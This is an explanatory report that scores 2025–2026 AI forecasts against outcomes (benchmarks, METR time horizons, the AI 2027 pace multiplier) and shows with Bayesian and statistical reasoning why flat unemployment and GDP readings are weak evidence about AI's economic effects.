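| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most members: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
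| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect by now | No large effect |

The time-horizon forecasts went out of date fastest. The longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the panel expected it to slightly more than double in eight months. On 8 May, while members were still answering, METR published a measurement of twice the earlier length.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI specialists underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to eighteen. The comparison with company heads is looser than the others because it relies on their public statements rather than answers to the panel's questions.

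Todd gives two reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last. So Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. If a score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% may look almost flat, but four more doublings would take it to 64%.

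The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Given that result, the 60% forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although it provided little indication that the event was only about a year away.

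The forecast of no large effect on GDP or employment came true, but it's hard to judge how much credit Todd deserves for it. The forecast didn't define a large effect, and his wording, that most of the economy would carry on "pretty much as normal for a while", fits many outcomes. It was also a fairly safe prediction, because large economies seldom change abruptly.

The economic forecast is more informative alongside the others. Someone who thought AI was mostly hype would have expected weak test scores and little economic effect, while someone who thought capability quickly turns into output would have expected both to rise. Todd and many other panel members expected rapid progress in AI without much economic effect, which is what happened. They underestimated how capable AI would become, so if they had known the 2026 test scores in advance, some might have wrongly predicted a larger economic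 effect.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

LEAP's forecasters underestimated progress, but another group did much better on some of the same measures. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, asked its readers to forecast that year's progress, and Epoch AI published the review of their forecasts. The 421 respondents came mainly through the newsletter and posts on X. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

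The last two columns below compare the error of the median forecast with the error from predicting no change. Weather forecasters use a similar check, comparing their forecasts with a prediction that tomorrow will be like today.

| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome | Error of the median | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
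| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 25.9 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 38.7 points |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
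| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

The respondents easily beat a forecast of no change on every quantity except public concern. Some had expected job losses and worries about safety to push concern up sharply, but it rose so slightly that a forecast of no change would have been closer.

Whether progress on FrontierMath was faster than expected depends on whose forecasts one uses. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd expected more progress than most LEAP members did, but about eight months after the survey still forecast a lower score for the end of 2026 than the survey's median for the end of 2025. So the actual scores were in line with the forecasts of AI Digest's readers, who expected unusually fast progress, but far ahead of what most LEAP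 members expected.

The starting figures also affected the results. Shortly before or during the survey, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score to 24%, but some respondents seem to have reasoned from the older numbers. A forecast of no change from 71.7% would have missed the SWE-bench outcome by 9.2 points, not much worse than the median forecast's 7.1. The revenue figure was also out of date, because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Respondents who knew that and assumed revenue would triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

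Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

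### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

A scenario makes so many connected predictions that a count of hits and misses would waste much of the information. If a company reaches a predicted revenue three months late, the prediction is technically wrong but reality is close behind. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, therefore gave the scenario's measurable predictions a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, 2 that it is moving twice as fast, and 0.5 that it is moving half as fast. One simple way to calculate it is:

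pace multiplier = time the scenario takes to reach a level ÷ time reality takes to reach it

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI's actual valuation reached $500 billion by October, after about six months, so this measure's multiplier is roughly 2/6, or 0.33.

Comparing dates has an advantage over comparing scores. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, so nobody can say that one improvement was twice as large as another. A ratio of times requires only agreement on when AI reached a given level. The choice of measures still matters, because AI may be ahead of expectations on one and behind on another.

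OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%. The 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model, or 0.66 times when compared with the graph they originally shared, which contained an error.

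Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, based on an average over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they considered these figures a worse guide.

The difference comes from weighting. Suppose a scenario has eight predictions about test scores, each with a multiplier of 0.9, and two about company finances, each at 0.3. The average of the two categories is 0.6. The mean of the ten predictions is 0.78 and their median is 0.9, because test scores count four times as much as finances. Averaging by category stops a topic from dominating because the scenario has many numbers about it, but it gives a lot of influence to a category with only one or two predictions. In the real grades the mean was below the median, which suggests that a few predictions were far behind.

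Lifland and Kokotajlo also converted the 65% into dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By July 2026 further data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up its own development more than it does at that point in the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this they calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later.

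Both results can be true because the 75% is the average pace of many measures since April 2025, while the five-month lead is for the level of one quantity in November 2026. That quantity took 19 months to reach a level the scenario reaches in 24, so its multiplier is 24/19, or about 1.26. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the other measures would on average have been at the levels the scenario reaches after about 14 months, nearly five months behind.

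The lead is much less certain than the average. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and the estimate covers a single company. The estimate also surprised the people who drew the conclusion. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4%. They looked for the flaw in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

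They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means a system so good that a company would rather lose its human researchers than do without it. Most of the simple extrapolations they tried gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they changed their forecast in the right direction but by too much. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also argues that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their internal work was going.

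### Time horizons on tests and at work

Many of these forecasts rely on METR's time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group behind AI 2027 calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, and reads off where it crosses 50% or 80%. The curve has the form:

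P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours has an 80% horizon of 5 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent that can do a task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold a year on the trend from 2019 to 2025.

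Expectations for this indicator have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. It didn't, and Greenblatt judged that progress that year had been only somewhat faster than before. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. By March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is only slightly above the forecast, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

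The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in task lengths might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

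Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the horizons are a poor guide to real work. Naam estimates horizons from models' scores on a general index of AI capability and compares them with data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their own companies. For the same models at 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours,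 which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

The largest ratios are partly due to the extrapolation. METR's own November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter. But even a more cautious figure for the best 80% horizon, the 6 hours Todd predicted for the end of 2026, would be 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

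Naam lists three objections from critics: the index may be a poor way to estimate horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last objection could matter a great deal, because if a quarter of the tasks that staff give an AI are impossible, even a perfect system would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon.

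METR's description of its test answers part of the criticism. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours without the background knowledge of someone already on the project. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, a range wide enough to include ratios of 33 to 177.

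Naam's claim about growth is harder to reconcile with METR's view. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, which would mean horizons at work are short now but lengthening quickly. Four months of data from one company can't settle the disagreement, but further readings of the same internal measure could.

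METR has begun to test AI on less tidy work. In one exercise, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### How the choice of predictions shapes a scorecard

The scorecards of the *State of AI Report* and AI Forecast Ledger look very different.

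| | State of AI Report | AI Forecast Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Whose predictions | Its own, about ten a year since 2018 | The most prominent public claims |
| Graded so far | 69 | 5 |
| Came true | 33 | 1 |
| Partly true | 13 | No such grade among the five |
| Missed | 23 | 4 |
| Share that came true | 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials | 20% |

The gap is poor evidence that Benaich's team forecasts better than the people in the ledger, whose famous predictions tend to be bold. The *State of AI Report* also predicts unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, but its team chooses how bold to be and grades its own predictions. The team admits that readers should be suspicious of partials. In the latest round, two of ten predictions were hits and five were partials, so the score is 20% if partials count as zero and 45% if they count as half.

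Both scorecards are also strict about deadlines. In 2018 the *State of AI Report* predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. The team graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A company head whose six-month prediction comes true after a year likewise gets a miss in the ledger, while Todd would call that person nearly right.

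The grading rule can even change which claim gets graded. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years. The ledger counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists grew. But Hinton's main claim was about how well AI would read scans, and the number of radiologists could have grown whether or not he was right. The ledger's verdict is sound for jobs, but grading the claim about skill would require a separate test of accuracy.

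Accuracy also varies by subject. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like. Most of the essay's technical predictions were right, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but many of its political and cultural ones were wrong, such as a huge surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. AI 2027 has a similar weakness. In its scenario, China centralises its AI labs by mid-2026, but they still compete independently.

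The *State of AI Report*'s record up to its 2024 edition shows the same pattern, though less clearly. Counting partly correct predictions as half, its predictions about research scored 63% and those about geopolitics 38%, but those about policy scored 67%. There were only four predictions on geopolitics and six on policy, so one different outcome would have changed the geopolitics score by 25 percentage points or the policy score by about 17.

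## What a flat reading can and cannot show

Someone who believed AI was already transforming the economy should lose some confidence after seeing the ordinary US employment and output figures of 2026. How much confidence they should lose depends on how likely those figures would have been if the belief were true.

### How far a flat reading should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

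odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is changing the economy fast and a 70% chance that it is changing it slowly. Then a new employment figure shows no change. A flat figure had a 95% chance of appearing if change is slow, and still an 80% chance if change is fast, because it is early and national totals take time to respond. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which lowers the odds of fast change from 0.43 (0.30/0.70) to 0.36. The probability of fast change therefore falls from 30% to about 27%.

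Suppose the same person sees a flat figure some years later, when fast change would probably have affected employment. If the probability of a flat figure under fast change is then only 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 0.21 and the person's belief in fast change falls to about 8%.

| When the reading comes | Chance of a flat reading if change is fast | Chance if change is slow | Belief after a flat reading | Belief after a reading that moved |
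|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8 | 0.95 | 27% | 63% |
| Later | 0.2 | 0.95 | 8% | 87% |

These numbers are assumptions, but they show why an early indicator can be worth watching even though a flat reading is weak evidence. A flat reading is likely under both views, so it lowers the belief by only three percentage points, while a change in the reading would more than double it.

People who disagree about flat economic figures usually disagree about the 0.8. Someone who thinks firms adopt new software within months would choose a lower number for 2026, so a flat figure should lower their confidence in the belief more. People may also be tempted to raise the number after seeing the figure, so an estimate written down beforehand is more reliable.

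### Why twelve flat months are not twelve pieces of evidence

If twelve monthly readings were independent, each would multiply the odds by 0.84. Together they would multiply the odds by 0.13, lowering the belief from 30% to about 5%. That drop is far too large, for two reasons.

Successive readings of an indicator can share data. The US unemployment rate, for example, comes from the Current Population Survey, which interviews each household for four months, leaves it out for eight, and interviews it for four more. The Census Bureau's *Basic CPS Household Nonresponse* explains that three quarters of the sample stays the same from one month to the next, so the monthly estimates are positively correlated. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the survey uses eight groups of households at a time. Twelve separate samples would need 96 groups, but a year of surveys uses only 27. The overlap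 makes estimates of change more accurate, but an unrepresentative group can affect several months' results.

The other reason matters more. If most firms had not reorganised their work around AI by January, most will not have done so by February either, so a flat January makes a flat February more likely even if change is fast. Suppose each flat month after the first has a probability of 0.98 under fast change and 0.99 under slow change. The other eleven months then multiply the odds of fast change by only 0.89 in total, and the belief in fast change ends the year at 24%. A single flat reading taken years later, when the two views predict different figures, would lower it much more.

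### How much job loss the unemployment rate could miss

Even a correct and timely measurement has a detection limit. The Current Population Survey tries to reach about 60,000 households a month, so its estimate of the unemployment rate would vary a little even if the true rate stayed the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistical summary table* therefore gives the smallest change that counts as statistically significant at the 90% confidence level. If nothing had really changed, an estimated change at least that large would appear about one time in ten. These were the thresholds for October 2026, when the labour force was 170.7 million:

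| Period | Change needed in the unemployment rate | Change needed in the number of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.21 percentage points | 369,000 |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 430,000 |
| 6 months | 0.27 | 460,000 |
| 9 months | 0.27 | 458,000 |

The estimated number of unemployed people fell by 200,000 in November, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported that the number had "changed little".

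The detection limit is higher than the threshold. If the true rate rose by exactly 0.21 points, sampling error would push the estimate below the threshold about half the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the standard error of the monthly change is about 0.21/1.645, or 0.13 points. The true rise would have to be about 0.32 points, or 540,000 people, to have an 80% chance of crossing the threshold, so if AI put that many additional people out of work in a month, there would still be nearly a one-in-five chance of a flat reading.

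Slow displacement is also hard to detect. If AI added 50,000 people a month to the unemployed and nothing else changed, unemployment would rise by 450,000 over nine months, just below the nine-month threshold.

The job cuts that employers blame on AI are much smaller than this. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 75,321 announced US job cuts in November for the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, which brought the AI total since January to 142,393, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. If all 142,393 people had lost their jobs on the same day and none had found another, the unemployment rate would have risen by about 0.08 percentage points. The count is imperfect, since employers choose the reason they give and some plans take years to carry out. Even if the true number were twice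 as high, the effect would be too small to confirm from the national rate.

Comparing longer periods can reveal an increase that monthly comparisons miss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* notes that only two monthly changes were significant between January 2024 and March 2026. With about 25 monthly changes and a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm each time, chance alone would produce two or three significant results. Yet unemployment did rise during those years, and the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) finds significant three-month increases in mid-2024 and September 2025.

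The threshold can also change. Between February 2022 and June 2025, the share of households that responded fell from 73.7% to 67.4%, and the monthly threshold rose from 0.18 to 0.21 points. The St. Louis Fed considers the loss of precision modest, though the 0.03-point increase represents about 50,000 people.

Researchers can look for AI's effect more directly by comparing workers whose jobs are more and less exposed to it. A 2026 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% whose tasks hardly appeared in the company's usage data. The smallest difference it could detect was about one percentage point. If the exposed group is a quarter of the labour force, one point is around 430,000 people, so the comparison is not much more sensitive than the national rate. Its advantage is that a recession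 affecting both groups equally would not look like an effect of AI, but the comparison would also miss an effect of AI that raised unemployment equally in both groups.

The study would easily detect mass job losses. It would also detect a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group, from about 3% to 6%, which is comparable to the national rise during the 2007–2009 recession. If every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, the exposed group's rate would reach 43% and the national rate would rise from 4% to 13%.

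### No effect, or one too small to find

The simplest explanation of a flat reading is that AI has had no effect on the quantity. Data can never prove this, but they can show that any effect is probably smaller than a certain size. Anthropic found that unemployment among workers exposed to AI had risen slightly relative to other workers since ChatGPT's release, but it could not distinguish the increase from zero. That is fairly good evidence against a relative rise of two or three percentage points, but almost none against a rise of 0.2 points.

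The explanation is more convincing when the most exposed workers or firms do no worse than the least exposed on several measures, each precise enough to reveal a difference that would matter. The effect must also have had time to appear.

### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

Computers are the best-known case of a long delay. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Messer recounts in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026) that businesses invested in computers for another decade before US productivity growth rose. Output per hour had grown by roughly 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, and it grew nearly twice as fast from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s.

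In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered one explanation for such delays, the productivity J-curve. The reorganising that a new technology requires is a kind of investment, but official statistics mostly count only its costs.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. One year, ten of them stop making units and redesign the process around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers have produced something valuable. The next year, all 100 workers use the new process and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates that year's improvement because the firm did part of the work the year before. In a whole economy, some firms will be redesigning their processes while others have already finished, and the national figure could stay flat for years.

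Messer says a 2025 Census Bureau working paper confirms the pattern in early industrial uses of AI. Messer, who founded an AI company, expects AI to take five to eight years to show up in productivity data, compared with fifteen for computers. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the effect should appear between late 2027 and late 2030, so flat figures would be evidence against the prediction in 2031 but not in 2026.

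When Solow made his remark about computers in 1987, nobody could tell from the productivity statistics whether the gains were late or would never come. People remember the remark because the gains did come, and they often use it to dismiss flat figures. But a technology that was everywhere for a few years and then disappointed would have produced the same statistics at first, so the Solow paradox shows only that flat figures can't distinguish late gains from gains that will never come.

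Delays can also occur when a problem is harder than it looked. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an older post on the blog Second Thoughts, gives the example of self-driving cars. Sixteen years after a successful 2007 contest for driverless vehicles, cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but still weren't ready for general use. According to the post, engineers couldn't learn how a car would deal with emergency crews until it could manage ordinary traffic. Each solved problem revealed others, such as people putting traffic cones on the bonnets to confuse the cars.

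If the effect is only late, the changes that lead to it should already be visible. More firms should be using AI for more of their work, spending on retraining and reorganisation should be rising, and the firms that started first should be past the dip. Anyone who attributes a flat reading to a delay should also say when the delay ought to end, because otherwise the same explanation would fit a flat reading in any year.

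### Why an explosion in capability may not bring explosive growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that economic growth could stay well below what many in the AI industry expect, even if AI keeps improving very fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and others have predicted 30% or even an economy that doubles every year. Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI capability is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

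They first calculate that an economy that doubles in 15 years grows by an average of 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6%. At the second rate, it would be a hundred times as large after 30 years. They think people who estimate how much richer the country will be in 15 years will arrive at lower growth rates than people who guess the rate directly.

A few flat years also can rule out only a little. If growth stayed at 2% for five years and then averaged 6.1% for the next ten, the economy would still double in 15 years.

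Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a standard textbook model, adding more machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, this limit weakens or disappears, and growth can take off. But they argue that five assumptions must all hold for this to happen soon:

- automation is fast and reaches the whole economy;
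- people keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates;
- someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value;
- AI automates research and development, so technology itself improves explosively.

The assumption about spending is probably the least obvious. Growth in total output is roughly the average of growth in each part of the economy, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose automated goods and services receive 20% of spending and their output grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is 7.6%. If automation makes these products so cheap that their share of spending falls to 5%, total growth drops to 3.4%, even though automated output still grows by 30%. People then spend more of their money on things AI cannot fully produce, such as services they want from another person or goods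 that need scarce materials.

The five things that must all go right for explosive growth are unlikely to be independent. AI good enough to automate research, for example, would probably also automate much other work. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would go right 17% of the time. Because they are probably linked, the chance could be considerably higher.

The two economists have bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would still win if growth reached 12%, so the bet does not test their 4–5% baseline or their claim about double-digit growth.

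Moll and Imas's argument differs from the J-curve because growth could stay moderate even after firms have finished adapting. Prices and spending could help distinguish the two explanations. If they are right about spending, automated services should become much cheaper and take a smaller share of people's budgets while total growth stays modest. If firms haven't finished adapting, most of that price fall has yet to happen. In either case, ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence against a capability explosion.

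### Movements that cancel out

An average can stay still while the groups in it move in different directions. In October 2026, the estimated overall US unemployment rate fell by only 0.03 percentage points from the month before. Among people aged 25 and over, it rose by 1.44 points for those without a high school diploma and fell by 0.54 for those with a diploma but no college education. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted both changes as statistically significant. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, a group so small that its losses barely affect the total.

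Breaking an average into groups reveals such movements but also produces false ones. The bureau tests 13 unemployment rates in its table, so chance alone would make one or two of the monthly changes look significant. In November the rate for people without a diploma fell from 5.8% to 5.0%, which suggests that part of October's jump was noise. Changes in small groups also have to be larger to be detected. The monthly threshold for people without a diploma was 1.11 percentage points, five times the national one. A difference between groups is more convincing if researchers chose the groups beforehand and the difference lasts for several readings.

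Effects can also cancel within a single figure. If someone loses a job to AI and looks for another, the unemployment rate rises, but if they give up looking, they no longer count as unemployed. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes November's fall in the rate to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year.

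Much of the yearly fall may come from the government's new population estimates. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the January 2026 update by itself lowered the share of people in the labour force by 0.4 percentage points. In an adult population of about 275 million, that is 1.1 million people.

The share of all adults who have a job is a useful check because it falls when people lose their jobs, whether they look for new work or give up. It stayed at 59.3% in November. If AI were pushing many people out of the labour force, this share should fall while the unemployment rate stays flat.

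AI may also create jobs in one place while removing them in another. Rainey credits massive AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Similarly, Messer points out that the largest cloud companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres, chips and power in 2025, and that underlying growth looks even flatter without this spending. Normal GDP growth could therefore include a large boost from building AI and very little from using it.

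Total flows can show changes that net figures hide. If AI were destroying and creating jobs in large and roughly equal numbers, hires and separations should both rise while total employment stayed flat. Hires and separations changed little in July 2026, when US employers hired 5.1 million people and 5.1 million left or lost their jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

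### Tests that are too hard and scales that are too wide

A test shows no progress while it is too hard for every system that takes it. Such floor effects are common when a task has many steps and one mistake spoils the result. Suppose each problem on a test has 20 steps, and a system's chance of getting a step right is the same every time:

| Chance of getting each step right | Score on the test |
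|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 70% to 80% is a substantial improvement, but the score hardly moves. Going from 90% to 99% raises the score by 70 percentage points. Someone watching only the score would conclude that progress had suddenly begun.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation that people find fairly easy, had a similar history. When it came out in March 2025, ordinary language models such as GPT-4.5 scored less than 1%, and the best models that reason step by step scored less than 5%. A chart of scores for several generations of GPT models would have been almost flat, although each generation was clearly more capable than the last. By June 2026 the best score listed in ARC Prize's *Results* was 89.2%, and on 17 November GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%.

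The next version left the floor even faster. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts AI in unfamiliar game-like environments. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a personal blog post, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%. The gap was real, but it closed within months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
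| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

An easier test of similar skills can show whether models with similarly low scores differ in ability. On ARC-AGI-3, Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17% and Inkling 2 Small 2.55%, which makes them look about equally incapable. On ARC-AGI-2, they scored 61.8% and 81.7%. If scores on the easier test are rising while those on the harder one stay near zero, the harder test is probably too hard to detect the improvement.

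A reading can also stay flat because scores are already near the test's maximum. The best score on ARC-AGI-1, the original version, was 98.5% in both June and November 2026. AI improved a great deal in those months, but the score could have risen by at most 1.5 percentage points.

A chart's scale can hide growth that has been measured accurately. US employers attributed 2.6 times as many job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. As a share of the labour force, these cuts rose from about 0.03% to 0.08%. That rise would be too small to notice on a chart of the unemployment rate, but it would look steep on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. If the cuts kept growing at the same rate for three more years, there would be about 2.5 million in 2029, or 1.5% of the labour force.

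That illustration would make a poor forecast. 中财网 reports that November's AI-related cuts were more than 16 times October's, and it is hard to see a trend in a series that irregular. A steady rise on the logarithmic scale over several years would be more convincing evidence of hidden growth. Total announced cuts, meanwhile, fell by 41%, which hid the rise in cuts blamed on AI. Blumenfeld's figures imply that more than half of the fall came from government employers.

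### Harm that people prevented

A count of accidents or attacks may stay flat because people took the danger seriously. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing computer systems that stored the year as two digits. Few important systems failed on 1 January 2000, which is consistent with both the repairs having prevented a disaster and the danger having always been small. People have argued ever since about which explanation is right.

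Counting attempts as well as successes helps explain a flat reading. If criminals tried to break into a group of companies 1,000 times one year and 2% of attempts succeeded, then tried 2,000 times the next year and 1% succeeded, there were 20 break-ins each year. The danger had grown and the defences had kept up, so it would be a mistake to cut the security budget because break-ins were flat.

When nobody can count attempts, researchers can compare places with stronger and weaker protection. If prevention explains the flat total, the less protected places should suffer more harm. If they don't, the threat was probably small, or they benefited from other people's precautions, as a company does when its software supplier fixes a flaw for every customer.

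### Missing and withheld data

A flat line on a chart can cover a period with no data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not collect unemployment data for October 2025 because of a federal government shutdown. A chart that joins September to November with a straight line implies a value for October that nobody measured. The gap also affects later comparisons, so the Bureau's table for October 2026 has dashes in place of the twelve-month changes.

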